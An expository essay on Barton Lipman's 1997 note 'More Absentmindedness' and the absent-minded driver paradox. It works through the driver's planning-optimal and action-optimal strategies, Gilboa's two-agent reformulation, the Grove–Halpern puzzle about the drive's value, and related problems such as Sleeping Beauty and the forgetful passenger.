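# Barton Lipman's "More Absentmindedness" and the Absent-Minded Driver

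## What is the absent-minded driver, and what does Lipman's note say about it?

*More Absentmindedness*, by Barton Lipman (1997), is a five-page note in economic theory about the absent-minded driver, a puzzle in which a person makes the best plan for a journey and then, when acting on it, seems to have good reason to do something else. The economists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein devised the puzzle, and drafts of their paper had drawn replies by 1995. They thanked Lipman, then at the University of Western Ontario and now at Boston University, among other colleagues for comments. Lipman (2026) lists the note in his curriculum vitae under "Reviews and Comments", separately from his refereed articles.

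The note appeared in *Games and Economic Behavior* in July 1997 (volume 20, issue 1, pages 97–101). RePEc, an online index of economics research, lists nine papers in that issue, all part of the same debate. The issue opens with Piccione and Rubinstein's original paper and closes with their reply to their critics. The Koninklijke Bibliotheek, the Dutch national library, catalogues it as a "Special Issue on Imperfect Recall".

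Lipman tries to reconcile some of the arguments about the puzzle, and makes three observations that he considers rather transparent. He holds that Itzhak Gilboa and, in a separate paper, Robert Aumann, Sergiu Hart and Motty Perry make essentially the same argument about what the driver should do. Deck and Sarangi (2006) put his point more strongly in *Inducing Absent-Mindedness in the Lab*, where they say that the two models are equivalent because both come down to the same calculations. Lipman also thinks Gilboa's version of the argument very clearly resolves another paradox, noticed by Adam Grove and Joseph Halpern, about how much the drive seems to be worth once it is under way. And he objects to an assumption behind much of the discussion, that there can be only one right model of the "perceptions" of an agent with imperfect recall.

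Much of the writing on the driver concerns the probability he should assign to being at each intersection. Lipman's last observation is about the driver's "perceptions", which include more than these beliefs. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, their reply to the critics, credit Lipman with describing a driver who assumes that whatever strategy he picks now will also apply at any later intersection. This is an assumption about what the driver controls, and two drivers could disagree about it even if they assigned the same probability to being at each intersection.

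### The driver's problem

In *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) describe a man in a bar late at night, planning his drive home. He has to take the highway and get off at the second exit, which is worth 4 to him. The first exit leads into a disastrous area, worth 0. If he drives past both exits, he cannot turn back and spends the night in a motel at the end of the highway, worth 1. The numbers are utilities, so between two gambles he prefers the one with the higher average. When he reaches an intersection, he cannot tell whether it is the first or the second, and he cannot remember whether he has already passed one. He knows this before he sets out. They assume he cannot use any external device, such as a note on the dashboard, to keep count.

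The problem can be drawn as a tiny tree. At the first intersection, "exit" ends the drive with a payoff of 0 and "continue" leads to the second intersection, where "exit" ends it with 4 and "continue" with 1. In game theory, an information set is a group of decision points that an agent cannot tell apart when at one of them. Both intersections are in the same information set, so the driver can give himself only one instruction, which must apply at both. Lipman marvelled that a game with one player and one information set could inspire so many ideas.

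An agent has imperfect recall if it loses information it once had, including information about what it has already done. Harold Kuhn distinguished games with perfect recall from games without it in 1953, and by Piccione and Rubinstein's account, traditional game theorists then neglected the second kind. In the usual form of imperfect recall, an agent learns the outcome of a chance event but forgets it before a later choice. An agent may also forget its own earlier move. The driver's case is stranger because he forgets that he has made a choice before. Piccione and Rubinstein named this special case absentmindedness, in which one path through the tree passes through the same information set more than once. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give nearly the same definitions in *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall*, where they cite the driver as a standard example and test algorithms for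 much larger problems of this kind.

"Forgetting" is a loose word here, because a driver at the seventeenth intersection may remember every intersection so far perfectly and still be unable to work out that this is the seventeenth. Piccione and Rubinstein also mention an older reading, which they trace to a 1957 paper by Isbell. On that reading, the decision maker is an organisation whose many agents share the same interests, act at different moments and all have the same instruction. The decision tree is the same on every reading, but it is much less obvious that one agent could change the instruction for all the others than that a driver could change his own mind.

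### The plan without randomising

Suppose first that the driver can only decide to exit or to continue. If he decides to exit, he leaves at the first intersection and gets 0. If he decides to continue, he ends up at the motel and gets 1. He can't get home, because that would require continuing at the first intersection and exiting at the second. So at the planning stage, before the drive begins, he decides to continue.

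At the action stage, he reaches an intersection. Someone who always continues passes both intersections on every drive, so it seems reasonable for him to give each probability 1/2. Exiting then appears to have an expected payoff of ½ × 0 + ½ × 4 = 2, compared with 1 for continuing. He would like to change the plan, although nothing unexpected has happened.

This calculation no longer holds if he acts on it. A driver who exits whenever he sees an intersection exits at the first one and gets 0 every time. The figure of 2 depends on his having a fair chance of already being at the second intersection, which he has only if he is the sort of driver who continues. Piccione and Rubinstein take the reasoning one step further. A driver who infers that he would have exited at the first intersection must conclude that he is still there, and from there continuing is better.

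Some later accounts spend little time on this version before turning to the one with randomising. In their reply, Piccione and Rubinstein say they think the example is fully paradoxical without it, and they see no obvious reason to assume that a decision maker has a randomising device. There is also some evidence that the paradox arises in people's actual choices. Deck and Sarangi showed students at the University of Arkansas a series of small highway maps for five seconds each, with a letter-matching task to divide their attention. Each map appeared twice, with others in between. The choice on the first showing applied to the first exit, and the choice on the second showing applied to the second. In a separate phase, the students made one choice for both exits. The relevant maps were those where the end of the road paid more than the first exit but less than the average of the two exits,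 as with payoffs of 0, 4 and 1. A substantial number of subjects behaved in a way consistent with the paradox.

### Randomising at each intersection

Let the driver now continue with probability p at whatever intersection he comes to, making a fresh draw each time. He exits at the first intersection with probability 1 − p, gets home with probability p(1 − p), and reaches the motel with probability p². Before the drive, his expected payoff is

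p² + 4p(1 − p) = 4p − 3p².

The slope of this expression is 4 − 6p, which is zero at p = 2/3, where the expected payoff is 8/3 − 4/3 = 4/3. Setting p = 2/3 is the planning-optimal strategy, meaning it has the highest expected payoff as judged before the drive. Even tossing a fair coin at each exit has an expected payoff of 1.25, which is better than always driving on to the motel.

The driver has to randomise on the road. If he tosses a coin once, in the bar, to decide whether to exit or continue at both intersections, he averages the payoffs 0 and 1 and gets 1/2. He gets home only if he continues at the first intersection and exits at the second, which requires a separate draw at each. Such draws can help him only because he is absentminded. Isbell showed, and Piccione and Rubinstein prove again, that without absentmindedness some strategy with no randomness always does at least as well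 as any randomised one. If no path meets an information set twice, the expected payoff is a straight-line function of the probabilities chosen there, so it is highest at one of the ends. The driver's path can meet his information set twice, so his expected payoff includes p multiplied by itself and forms a curve whose highest point can lie in the middle.

Randomising lets the driver plan for something better than the motel, but it does not remove the conflict between the plan he makes at the bar and the choice he would make on the road. Seeing this requires specifying what he should believe when he sees an intersection.

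### What the driver believes, and why he wants to switch

Piccione and Rubinstein tie his beliefs to frequencies. Imagine the same driver making the same trip very many times with the same p. He comes to the first intersection on every trip and to the second on a fraction p of them. Of all his visits to intersections, then, the share that are visits to the first is

1 / (1 + p).

With p = 2/3, three hundred trips produce three hundred visits to the first intersection and two hundred to the second, so 3/5 of all visits are to the first. Beliefs that match these visiting frequencies are called consistent. The formula resembles Bayes' rule for revising a probability in light of evidence, but Piccione and Rubinstein warn that the similarity is only in the notation. In Bayes' rule, the denominator is the probability of the evidence and cannot exceed one. Here it is 1 + p, the average number of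 intersections per trip. It can exceed one because being at the first intersection and being at the second do not exclude each other over a whole drive, since anyone who reaches the second has been at the first.

Write a for the driver's probability of being at the first intersection, and suppose that he considers a new p, to apply now and at any intersection still to come. If he is at the first, the rest of the drive is worth 4p − 3p², just as it was in the bar. If he is at the second, it is worth p + 4(1 − p) = 4 − 3p. His expected payoff is

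a(4p − 3p²) + (1 − a)(4 − 3p).

Piccione and Rubinstein give the best choice as p = (7a − 3)/(6a), or 0 where that is negative. They leave out the step of setting the slope of his expected payoff, 7a − 3 − 6ap, to zero. With a = 3/5, the answer is p = 1/3, so the driver who planned to continue two times in three now wants to continue one time in three. He holds a fixed at 3/5 while choosing p because a reflects how he has driven so far, and he passed any earlier intersection under the old plan.

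Working out both expressions for a few values of p gives the following.

| Probability of continuing, p | Expected payoff before the drive | Expected payoff at an intersection, with a = 3/5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 8/5 |
| 1/3 | 1 | 9/5 |
| 2/3 | 4/3 | 8/5 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

*Rational updating at the crossroads* (Milano and Perea, 2023), a recent retelling, derives the same belief of 0.6 but then mistakenly describes the driver as tempted to leave the highway for certain. Leaving for certain earns 8/5, compared with 1 for continuing for certain. But staying with p = 2/3 also earns 8/5, and p = 1/3 earns 9/5. The table also shows the difficulty that Grove and Halpern raised, since the unchanged plan is worth 4/3 in the bar and 8/5 on the road.

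As in the version without randomising, the improvement never arrives. The driver has no way to keep his change of mind for the second intersection. If this reasoning persuades him, it persuades him at the first intersection as well, and a driver who continues with probability 1/3 throughout averages 1 per trip, which is what the motel was worth. (Only at p = 4/9 would a driver who reasons like this feel no wish to switch, and that strategy, too, pays less than 4/3 over the whole drive.)

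Piccione and Rubinstein say that the paradox survives under both of their definitions of the driver's beliefs. He would be content with 2/3 only if he were certain that he was at the first intersection, which they call an unreasonable belief for someone who often drives past it. Besides the rule that gives the first intersection 3/5, they consider one other rule sensible. It gives each complete route its original probability and divides that equally among the intersections on the route. Beliefs formed this way are called z-consistent. At p = 2/3, the route that ends at the first exit has probability 1/3, all of which goes to the first intersection. The routes through both intersections have a combined probability of 2/3, half of which goes to the first. The driver therefore gives the first intersection 2/3 instead of 3/5. The same formula then gives a preferred p of 5/12, so he still wants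 to abandon the plan, though less drastically.

### The two principles that collide

Piccione and Rubinstein see in the example a conflict between two ways of reasoning at the intersection, each of which seems harmless on its own. On the first, a person who has chosen an optimal strategy need not reconsider it when acting unless his information or preferences have changed. The driver knew for certain that he would come to an intersection, and he wants the same things as before, so he should keep to his plan. On the second, a person should always maximise expected payoff given his current beliefs. This leads the driver to switch to p = 1/3, or to exit if he cannot randomise.

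Economists were used to plans that break down because tastes change or new facts come in along the way. Here, the driver wants to change his plan when all that has happened is that he has reached an exit, the occasion he made the plan for. It is debatable whether reaching the exit tells him anything new. Milano and Perea argue that it does, because he learns at least that he has not already turned off into the bad area. Aumann, Hart and Perry accept that the driver weighs different things at the two stages, but they find no inconsistency between his conclusions. In *The Absent-Minded Driver* (1997), they call Piccione and Rubinstein's analysis "questionable" and the example itself "provocative and worth having".

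Piccione and Rubinstein call commitment to the planning-optimal strategy "obviously the normative rule of behavior" if the driver can bind himself in the bar. They could not settle which step in the reasoning on the road is at fault. One step they suspect is applying the second principle to a case like this one. In Leonard Savage's theory, the classic foundation for maximising expected utility, the possible states of the world do not depend on what the agent does. "Being at the second intersection" is not such a state, because the driver can be there only if he continued at the first.

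## Do Gilboa and Aumann, Hart and Perry give the same argument?

When the driver changed his mind on the road, he was choosing one new p for the intersection in front of him and any still to come. Both replies that Lipman compares rule out that choice. Aumann and colleagues keep a single driver and limit what he can decide at each intersection. Gilboa (1997), in *A Comment on the Absent-Minded Driver Paradox*, wants to rewrite the problem so that nobody faces the same decision twice. Both arrive at p = 2/3, the planning-optimal strategy, and we can reconstruct from their premises why the calculations match exactly. But they disagree about whether the driver has a planning stage, and Gilboa's version has a solution that no single driver could carry out.

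### One driver, one intersection at a time

Aumann, Hart and Perry argue that the driver can determine his action only at the intersection where he is. They add, in words that Piccione and Rubinstein quote, that "whatever reasoning obtains at one [intersection] must obtain also at the other", and that the driver knows this.

The driver controls only the present intersection, so he must treat his probability of continuing at the other one as a fixed number, q, while he works out what to do. The same reasoning applies at both intersections, so the probability he settles on must equal q. He must impose this equality only after finding the best choice for a fixed q. If he let q vary with his choice, he would be assuming that he controls the other intersection too. A probability of continuing that is best given q and equal to q is action-optimal.

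Suppose, then, that he continues with probability q at the other intersection. By the frequency rule for beliefs, he is at the first intersection with probability 1/(1 + q) and at the second with probability q/(1 + q). Exiting pays 0 at the first and 4 at the second, so on average it pays

4q / (1 + q).

If he continues from the first intersection, he comes to the second, where he exits with probability 1 − q. That is worth 4(1 − q) + q, or 4 − 3q. If he continues from the second, he gets 1. The average payoff from continuing is therefore

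[(4 − 3q) + q] / (1 + q) = (4 − 2q) / (1 + q).

| Probability of continuing at the other intersection, q | Payoff from exiting here | Payoff from continuing here |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 1/3 | 1 | 5/2 |
| 2/3 | 8/5 | 8/5 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 |

If q is below 2/3, he does better to continue for certain, which contradicts the assumption that he continues with a probability below 2/3. If q is above 2/3, he does better to exit for certain, which is also a contradiction. Only q = 2/3 is stable. He is then indifferent between exiting and continuing, so continuing with probability 2/3 is as good as any other choice, but no better. Given q = 2/3, he would also expect 8/5 from exiting for certain, but the requirement that he reason in the same way at both intersections rules this out.

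The top and bottom rows of the table cover a driver who cannot randomise. At each intersection he should do the opposite of what he does at the other, so he has no action-optimal choice, though his best plan in the bar is still to continue. This gap matters because the paradox does not depend on randomising.

Piccione and Rubinstein had already set out the same condition in their original paper, calling it "modified multiself" consistency, and they thanked Aumann and the game theorist Roger Myerson for discussions that helped to shape it. They had also checked that exiting and continuing both have an expected payoff of 8/5. (One sentence in the paper seems to give 2/3 as the probability of exiting, but their calculation requires it to be the probability of continuing.) So they accepted the arithmetic, but they offered the condition as one possible way to resolve the paradox, whereas Aumann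 and colleagues hold that it is the only correct approach.

### Two agents with the same interests

Gilboa starts from the rule that a decision problem should be set up so that no information set contains more than one decision point on the same path. The driver's information set breaks this rule, so Gilboa reformulates the problem with two agents who have identical payoffs. Chance determines which agent acts first, with equal probability. If the first agent exits, the drive ends, and if he continues, the other agent makes the next decision. Neither knows whether he is first or second. Each makes at most one decision per drive, so neither has an earlier decision of his own to forget.

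Take one of these agents and let q be the other's probability of continuing. He acts first with probability 1/2. He acts second with probability q/2, since the other agent must come first and then continue. Given that he is acting at all, his probability of being first is

(1/2) / (1/2 + q/2) = 1 / (1 + q).

Aumann, Hart and Perry's driver holds the same belief, but the agent reaches it by the ordinary form of Bayes' rule. He cannot be both first and second on one drive, so the denominator is a probability and cannot exceed one. The payoffs attached to the two positions are the same as before, so he too compares 4q/(1 + q) with (4 − 2q)/(1 + q) and is indifferent only when q = 2/3.

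Lambert, Marple and Shoham (2018), in *On Equilibria in Games with Imperfect Recall*, agree with Lipman that the two comments differ in form but not in substance. They are right about this example. But Gilboa's version adds to the case for 2/3 by giving a reason for the frequency rule. A critic who doubts that the driver should count visits to intersections can still accept Bayes' rule for the agents.

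### Why the answer is the same as the plan

The payoff from continuing minus the payoff from exiting is (4 − 6q)/(1 + q). The numerator is the slope, at p = q, of the expected payoff the driver calculates in the bar, 4p − 3p².

If the driver in the bar raises p slightly, he changes what happens at the first intersection, which he always reaches, and at the second, which he reaches with probability p. The total effect is the sum of these two effects, weighted by 1 and p. A driver on the road weights the same two effects by 1/(1 + q) and q/(1 + q), and Gilboa's agent, before he knows whether he will act, weights them by 1/2 and q/2. The three pairs of weights are in the same proportion, so the three decision makers always agree on whether a change is an improvement, though they can disagree about how much it is worth.

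No such improvement is available at a planning-optimal strategy. Piccione and Rubinstein prove this for decision problems in general, showing that every planning-optimal strategy is action-optimal. Their result depends on the frequency rule. With z-consistent beliefs, which give the first intersection a probability of 2/3 when q = 2/3, the expected payoff is 4/3 from exiting and 5/3 from continuing, so the driver would want to continue for certain and the plan would fail again.

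Lambert and colleagues extend the equivalence to games with any finite number of players, using a construction they credit to Gilboa. They sort the decision points in each information set by how many times the player has already been in that set, and create one agent for each level. The agents are then randomly assigned to the levels without learning which level they got. In the new game nobody forgets anything. As long as all the agents from one information set behave alike, each ranks the available actions exactly as the original player would when changing only the present action. The proof again relies on the fact that dividing by a positive number doesn't change the ranking.

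Board (2003), however, finds a limit to Piccione and Rubinstein's result in *The Not-So-Absent-Minded Driver* by dropping the usual assumption that information sets partition the decision points, with each point in exactly one set. Piccione and Rubinstein themselves mention a driver who would recognise the first intersection but who, at the second, could not tell which of the two it was. A partition cannot represent this one-way uncertainty. Without the assumption, Board constructs a counterexample in which a planning-optimal strategy is not action-optimal, and also finds that an agent with more information may do worse than one with less. The counterexample does not apply to the original driver, who is equally lost at both intersections, but it shows that the agreement between plan and action depends on how we model what the agent knows.

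### What the planning stage adds

Aumann, Hart and Perry recognise that an action-optimal choice need not be planning-optimal, and that a problem may have several action-optimal choices. Neither happens with the driver's usual payoffs, because they give an expected-payoff curve with a single peak.

If the payoffs are changed to 1 for the first exit, 0 for the second and 2 for the end of the road, the driver's expected payoff in the bar is (1 − p) + 2p². This is highest at p = 1, where he gets 2. But always exiting is action-optimal too. A driver who always exits knows that he is at the first intersection, and if he continued he would exit at the second and get 0 instead of 1. Continuing with probability 1/4 is also action-optimal, since exiting and continuing then both have an expected payoff of 4/5 at an intersection. In the bar, that strategy has an expected payoff of 7/8, the lowest for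 any p. The reasoning at an intersection gives him no basis for choosing among the three strategies.

For Aumann, Hart and Perry, this is the purpose of the planning stage. According to Piccione and Rubinstein, they say that because the driver is absentminded, "coordination can take place only before he starts out". In the bar, he picks the best of the action-optimal strategies, and he has no reason to depart from it on the road. Gilboa's argument has no planning stage. His two agents would face the same three possibilities. Both would prefer to be continuing for certain, but neither could bring this about by changing his own behaviour while the other kept exiting.

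An example from Lambert and colleagues makes the drawback easier to see. A driver who cannot tell two exits apart is running from a policeman, who can wait either at the first exit or at the end of the highway. A camera guarantees that she is caught if she takes the second exit. She gets 1 if she escapes and 0 if not. If she must use the same probability at each exit, the game has no Nash equilibrium, which is a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing strategy alone. Against any fixed strategy of the policeman, she does best by either always exiting or always continuing. The policeman then does best to wait where she will end up, which gives her a reason to switch.

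If she can change only her present action, an equilibrium does exist. She continues with probability of about 0.62, and the policeman waits at the first exit with probability of about 0.45. Lambert and colleagues prove that every finite game has an equilibrium of this kind. But 0.62 is the worst probability she could choose against that policeman. She escapes only about 38% of the time, while always taking the first exit would succeed about 55% of the time. A driver with a planning stage would notice this before setting out, and it is an equilibrium only because she cannot revise her whole plan. Lambert and colleagues accept that their approach may be less relevant where a player has more control over future actions.

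### The solution worth 2

Gilboa's game also has solutions that have no counterpart in the driver's problem. If one agent continues with probability p and the other with probability q, the expected payoff before the drive is

½[p(4 − 3q) + q(4 − 3p)] = 2p + 2q − 3pq.

When p = q this is the driver's own formula, 4p − 3p². But suppose one agent always exits and the other always continues. If the exiting agent comes first, which happens half the time, they get 0. Otherwise the continuing agent goes past the first exit, the other agent takes the second, and they get 4. The average is 2, well above 4/3, and neither agent could do better by changing alone. Piccione and Rubinstein point out that the original driver cannot achieve this. He is a single agent, so the same instruction applies at both exits.

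We recover 2/3 only if we restrict attention to equilibria in which the agents behave alike. Aumann, Hart and Perry assume this restriction when they say that the same reasoning must hold at both intersections. In the two-agent game it is an extra requirement, which is reasonable if the agents have no way to settle who will play which part.

An experiment suggests that this condition matters in practice. In *Absent-minded drivers in the lab*, Huck and Müller (2000) argue that the standard methods of experimental economics cannot make people absentminded, so they tested Gilboa's game instead. They paired subjects, with identical payoffs for both members. According to Deck and Sarangi, chance assigned one member of each pair to the first exit and the other to the second, and each had to choose without knowing which exit was theirs or whether the other had already chosen. When subjects met a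 new random partner each time, their behaviour came close to the equilibrium that matches the driver's plan, in which both agents use the same probabilities. When they played repeatedly with the same partner, they settled into a pattern where one exited and the other stayed on the road.

Huck and Müller report strong support for the equilibrium prediction under random matching. This is good evidence about how two people with common interests behave when they cannot coordinate, but weaker evidence about the driver. Deck and Sarangi object that a subject who exits is gambling with someone else's payoff as well as their own. They also cite research suggesting that people like to let others make decisions, which would make subjects less willing to exit than a lone driver.

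### Whether the driver is really two agents

Piccione and Rubinstein find it hard to believe that anyone would think of the drive as a game between two selves, each equally likely to go first and each taking the other's behaviour as given. They say that most game theorists treat a game as a physical description of a situation, though it can also describe how the players see the situation. They think Gilboa's game does neither. They also object that it avoids the paradox by excluding, by definition, a driver who can control what he does at a later intersection.

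Gilboa has a principled reply, that his setup follows from "the classical lore of decision theory" and the paradox comes from breaking its often unstated rules. The two-agent game does avoid the difficulty that Piccione and Rubinstein raised about Savage's theory, that whether the driver is at the second intersection depends on his own act. In Gilboa's game, whether an agent is second depends on chance and on what the other agent did, not on his own choice.

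This is a good reason to prefer the two-agent game if one wants to apply Savage's theory, but it gives little reason to think that the driver sees himself as two agents, and Piccione and Rubinstein's objection seems fair on this point. The game fits Isbell's organisation much better. Two employees who share a goal, cannot communicate and do not know which of them is acting first are in the position Gilboa describes, and they are already separate people, so nobody has to imagine a divided self. Lambert and colleagues likewise find their approach particularly relevant to organisations whose members cannot coordinate.

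## Why does the drive seem worth more at an intersection than at the start?

Even a driver who keeps to his plan faces a puzzle, which Lipman thinks Gilboa's two agents resolve. Suppose the driver settles on p = 2/3, the planning-optimal strategy, and never considers changing it. He expects a payoff of 4/3 in the bar but 8/5 at an intersection, even though he was certain to reach one and p is the same. Grove and Halpern raised this problem in *On the Expected Value of Games with Absentmindedness* (1997), and Piccione and Rubinstein quote their version of it. In the bar, the driver would accept 4/3 as a fair price for giving up the game, but he would refuse the same offer once he saw an exit.

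### Where the extra value comes from

At the first intersection the whole drive is still ahead, so it is worth 4/3. At the second, the driver gets 4 with probability 1/3 and 1 with probability 2/3, which is worth 2. By the frequency rule he gives these positions probabilities of 3/5 and 2/5, so he expects

3/5 × 4/3 + 2/5 × 2 = 8/5.

Out of 300 drives, 100 end at the first exit with a payoff of 0. The other 200 have a total payoff of 400, so the average over all 300 drives is 4/3. Now suppose that someone records the current drive's eventual payoff at every intersection. Each drive with a positive payoff is recorded twice, and each drive with a payoff of 0 is recorded once. The entries total 800 over 500 visits, an average of 8/5 per visit. Both averages are correct, but the first is per drive and the second is per visit. They would be equal if p were 1, because every drive would then include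 two visits.

### What a turn tells one of Gilboa's agents

Lipman credits Gilboa's argument with a "resolution" (the quotation marks are his). The calculation that follows is a reconstruction from Gilboa's game, not Lipman's own.

If both agents continue with probability 2/3, an agent's probability of getting a turn, whether first or second, is 1/2 + 1/2 × 2/3 = 5/6. If he gets one, he expects 8/5. If he doesn't, the other agent has already taken the first exit and they both get 0. Before the drive, then, he expects

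5/6 × 8/5 + 1/6 × 0 = 4/3.

His earlier estimate allowed for a 1/6 chance that his partner would turn off into the disastrous area before he could do anything. Getting a turn rules this out, which raises his estimate only because the first exit's payoff is so low. If that payoff were 3 and the agents still continued with probability 2/3, the drive would be worth 7/3 beforehand and 11/5 to an agent with a turn. Getting a turn would then lower his estimate, but the average over both cases would still equal the value beforehand, since 5/6 × 11/5 + 1/6 × 3 = 7/3.

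So the agents have no puzzle, but the driver is in a different position because he acts on every drive. Gilboa grants in his abstract that the decision maker learns nothing new "apart from the mere fact that she was called upon to act". One of his agents learns something from being called upon, but the driver already knew in the bar that he would be. Piccione and Rubinstein offer no answer on this point and refer readers to Lipman.

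A small change to Grove and Halpern's offer would give the driver something to learn. Suppose a man who wants to pay him to quit tosses a fair coin before the drive to decide which exit to wait at. The driver will meet him on 5/6 of drives. If they meet, the driver should expect 8/5 from carrying on with his plan, because he has learned the same thing that Gilboa's agent learns from getting a turn.

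If the man waits at both exits, the driver learns nothing from meeting him, and 8/5 is a poor guide to which offers to accept. Suppose the man offers 1.5. A driver who always refuses averages 4/3, while one who always accepts gets 1.5 at the first exit. The two-agent calculation gives the value of the drive on an occasion selected by chance, so it fits the driver's case only if something in his situation makes that selection.

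### Two ways to spread probability over the routes

Grove and Halpern argue that when a player is absentminded, the expected value of a game partway through is not well defined without further assumptions. Under some reasonable assumptions, they find no inconsistency over time. Other assumptions support Piccione and Rubinstein's calculations, but Grove and Halpern think that anyone who spells these assumptions out will no longer find the result paradoxical.

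They pair each complete route with each intersection on it. The driver has five pairs, one for the route that ends at the first exit and two each for the routes to his home and the motel. One of their measures gives every pair the full original probability of its route, then scales the numbers down so that they add up to one, which produces consistent beliefs. The other divides each route's probability equally among its intersections, which produces z-consistent beliefs. With p = 2/3, the two measures compare as follows.

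| Route | Payoff | Probability in the bar | Probability at an intersection, z-consistent | Probability at an intersection, consistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off at the first exit | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/5 |
| Home | 4 | 2/9 | 2/9 | 4/15 |
| Motel | 1 | 4/9 | 4/9 | 8/15 |
| Expected payoff | | 4/3 | 4/3 | 8/5 |

The z-consistent measure doesn't change the probability of any route, so the value stays at 4/3. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (2023) calls the frequency rule GT and the z-consistent rule GDH. The T and the H refer to the "thirder" and "halfer" answers to the Sleeping Beauty problem, which grew out of another example in Piccione and Rubinstein's paper. In that problem, researchers wake a woman once if a fair coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and make her forget each waking. Thirders hold that on waking she should give heads a probability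 of 1/3, and halfers that it should stay at 1/2.

Schwarz (2008) argues in *The Absentminded Driver*, a draft subtitled "no paradox for halfers", that the driver's trouble comes entirely from thirder reasoning. But a z-consistent belief about where he is isn't enough to keep the value at 4/3. That belief puts him at the first intersection with probability 2/3. If he also expects to continue from there with probability 2/3, the drive is worth 2/3 × 4/3 + 1/3 × 2 = 14/9, which is still more than it was worth in the bar. To get back to 4/3, he has to believe that if he is at the first intersection, he will continue with probability only 1/2. The probability is lower because the measure assigns the first intersection all the probability of the route that ends at the first exit, but only half the probability of the routes that go further.

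This is hard to accept, because the driver has set his randomising device to 2/3 and has not used it yet, so it is unclear why he should expect it to behave as if he had set it to 1/2. Schwarz nevertheless accepts the consequence. On his view, a driver who does not know where he is should be 2/3 confident that the draw at the first intersection favours continuing, because that is the known chance. If he learned that he was still at that intersection, he would have evidence that the draw does not favour continuing.

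### The bet that the z-consistent agent always takes

Piccione and Rubinstein find both rules reasonable but show that z-consistent beliefs expose an agent to what they call a sort of "money pump". In their example, chance sends the agent left or right with equal probability. He reaches one decision point on the left and two on the right, where he always continues from the first to the second. He cannot tell the three points apart. Z-consistent beliefs give the left-hand point a probability of 1/2 and the others 1/4 each, whereas the frequency rule gives each of the three points 1/3.

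At every decision point, someone offers him a bet in which he gains $1.10 if he is on the left and loses $1 otherwise. With z-consistent beliefs he expects to gain 5 cents, so he always accepts. But on the right he accepts twice and loses $2. His average result is

½ × 1.10 − ½ × 2 = −0.45,

a loss of 45 cents each time he goes through the problem. An agent who followed the frequency rule would expect to lose 30 cents on each bet and would decline.

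The loss depends on settling the bet at every visit. If the agent could win or lose only once per run, the same bet would earn him 5 cents on average, and he would be wrong to decline it. *Sleeping Beauty Reconsidered* (Halpern 2018) uses a bet that settles only once to make thirders lose money. Before she goes to sleep, the woman pays $15 for a bet that returns $30 if the coin lands heads. Each time she wakes, she can pay $20 for a bet that returns $30 if it lands tails, but however often she accepts, she pays and collects only once. A thirder regards both bets as fair, but if she takes both, she loses $5 whichever way the coin lands.

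So neither rule is safe under every method of settling bets. The driver receives one payoff per drive, however many exits he passes, which favours the z-consistent value of 4/3. His choices at the exits are more like the repeated bets, because a change in p takes effect at every intersection he reaches. To judge those choices one at a time, he needs the frequency rule, because z-consistent beliefs would make him want to depart from his plan.

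### The forgetful passenger

Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Forgetful Passenger*, separate the question of value from the question of control by moving the absent-minded person to the passenger seat. The car exits with probability 1/2 at each of two intersections, and the passenger has no influence over it. He cannot tell the intersections apart or remember passing one. At the start, he gives the car a probability of 1/4 of reaching the end of the road. At an intersection, he thinks he is at the first with probability 2/3 and at the second with probability 1/3, so his probability for the end of the road becomes

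2/3 × 1/4 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/3.

Now someone offers him a ticket for $30 that pays $100 if the car reaches the end. At the start he would expect to lose $5 on it, but at an intersection he would expect to gain $3.33. He knows at the start that he will reach an intersection and buy a ticket there, so it seems he might as well buy one right away.

Aumann and colleagues explain why he shouldn't. Being at the start is like knowing for certain that one is at the first intersection, where the ticket is a bad buy. At the second intersection it is worth $50. The passenger cannot buy only there, but a policy of buying at every intersection still pays. Half the time he ends up with one losing ticket, a quarter of the time with two losing tickets, and a quarter of the time with two winning ones. On average he gains

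½ × (−30) + ¼ × (−60) + ¼ × (200 − 60) = $5.

If someone asked him at the start, he would also plan to buy at every intersection, so his plan and his later choices agree. However, a ticket bought at the start differs in value from one bought on the road. Aumann and colleagues conclude that there is no inconsistency over time and no paradox. *Remarks on the absentminded driver* (2003) contains a similar diagnosis, that the driver's valuation changes because his circumstances have changed, even though he expected the change all along.

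A passenger with z-consistent beliefs would keep his probability at 1/4, value the ticket at $25 and turn it down at both intersections. He would avoid the change of mind but miss an average gain of $5. But if he could hold only one ticket per drive, he would be right to refuse.

The calculation from Gilboa's game also works here. Suppose two passengers are in the car, and each is awake at only one intersection, with a coin toss deciding who gets which. A given passenger sees an intersection with probability 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 3/4. If he sees one, he assigns a probability of 1/3 to the car reaching the end of the road. If he sleeps through the drive, the car must have left at the first exit. Before the drive, his probability that it will reach the end is therefore 3/4 × 1/3 = 1/4, which is the correct value.

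### The same jump without absentmindedness

Aumann and colleagues add a second example, in which a passenger forgets things but no path goes through the same information set twice. His probability of reaching a particular destination is 1/3 at the start and is sure to rise to 1/2 later. A ticket paying $100 if he gets there is therefore worth $33.33 at the start and $50 at either of the two information sets.

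In a simple case with the same numbers, a passenger is equally likely to be driven down any of three roads. The first goes past a church, the second goes past a mill, and the third goes past the church and then the mill to the prize. The passenger recognises each landmark, but by the time he sees the mill he has forgotten whether he passed the church. At the church he could be on the first or third road, and at the mill he could be on the second or third, so at either landmark he gives the prize road a probability of 1/2. He is certain to see at least one landmark, so he knows from the start that his probability will rise from 1/3 to 1/2.

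Z-consistent beliefs cannot prevent this rise. As Piccione and Rubinstein note, the two rules for beliefs are identical when there is no absentmindedness, so halfers and thirders both arrive at 1/2. Schwarz's remedy works for the driver but not for this passenger.

Gilboa's rule for setting up decision problems does not help either, because this case already obeys it. The idea that getting a turn is informative still applies, provided each landmark has its own agent. The agent at the church gets a turn on two of the three roads, and 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3. The same calculation holds for the agent at the mill. If Lipman's resolution is to ask how likely a particular agent was to get a turn, it covers forgetting in general.

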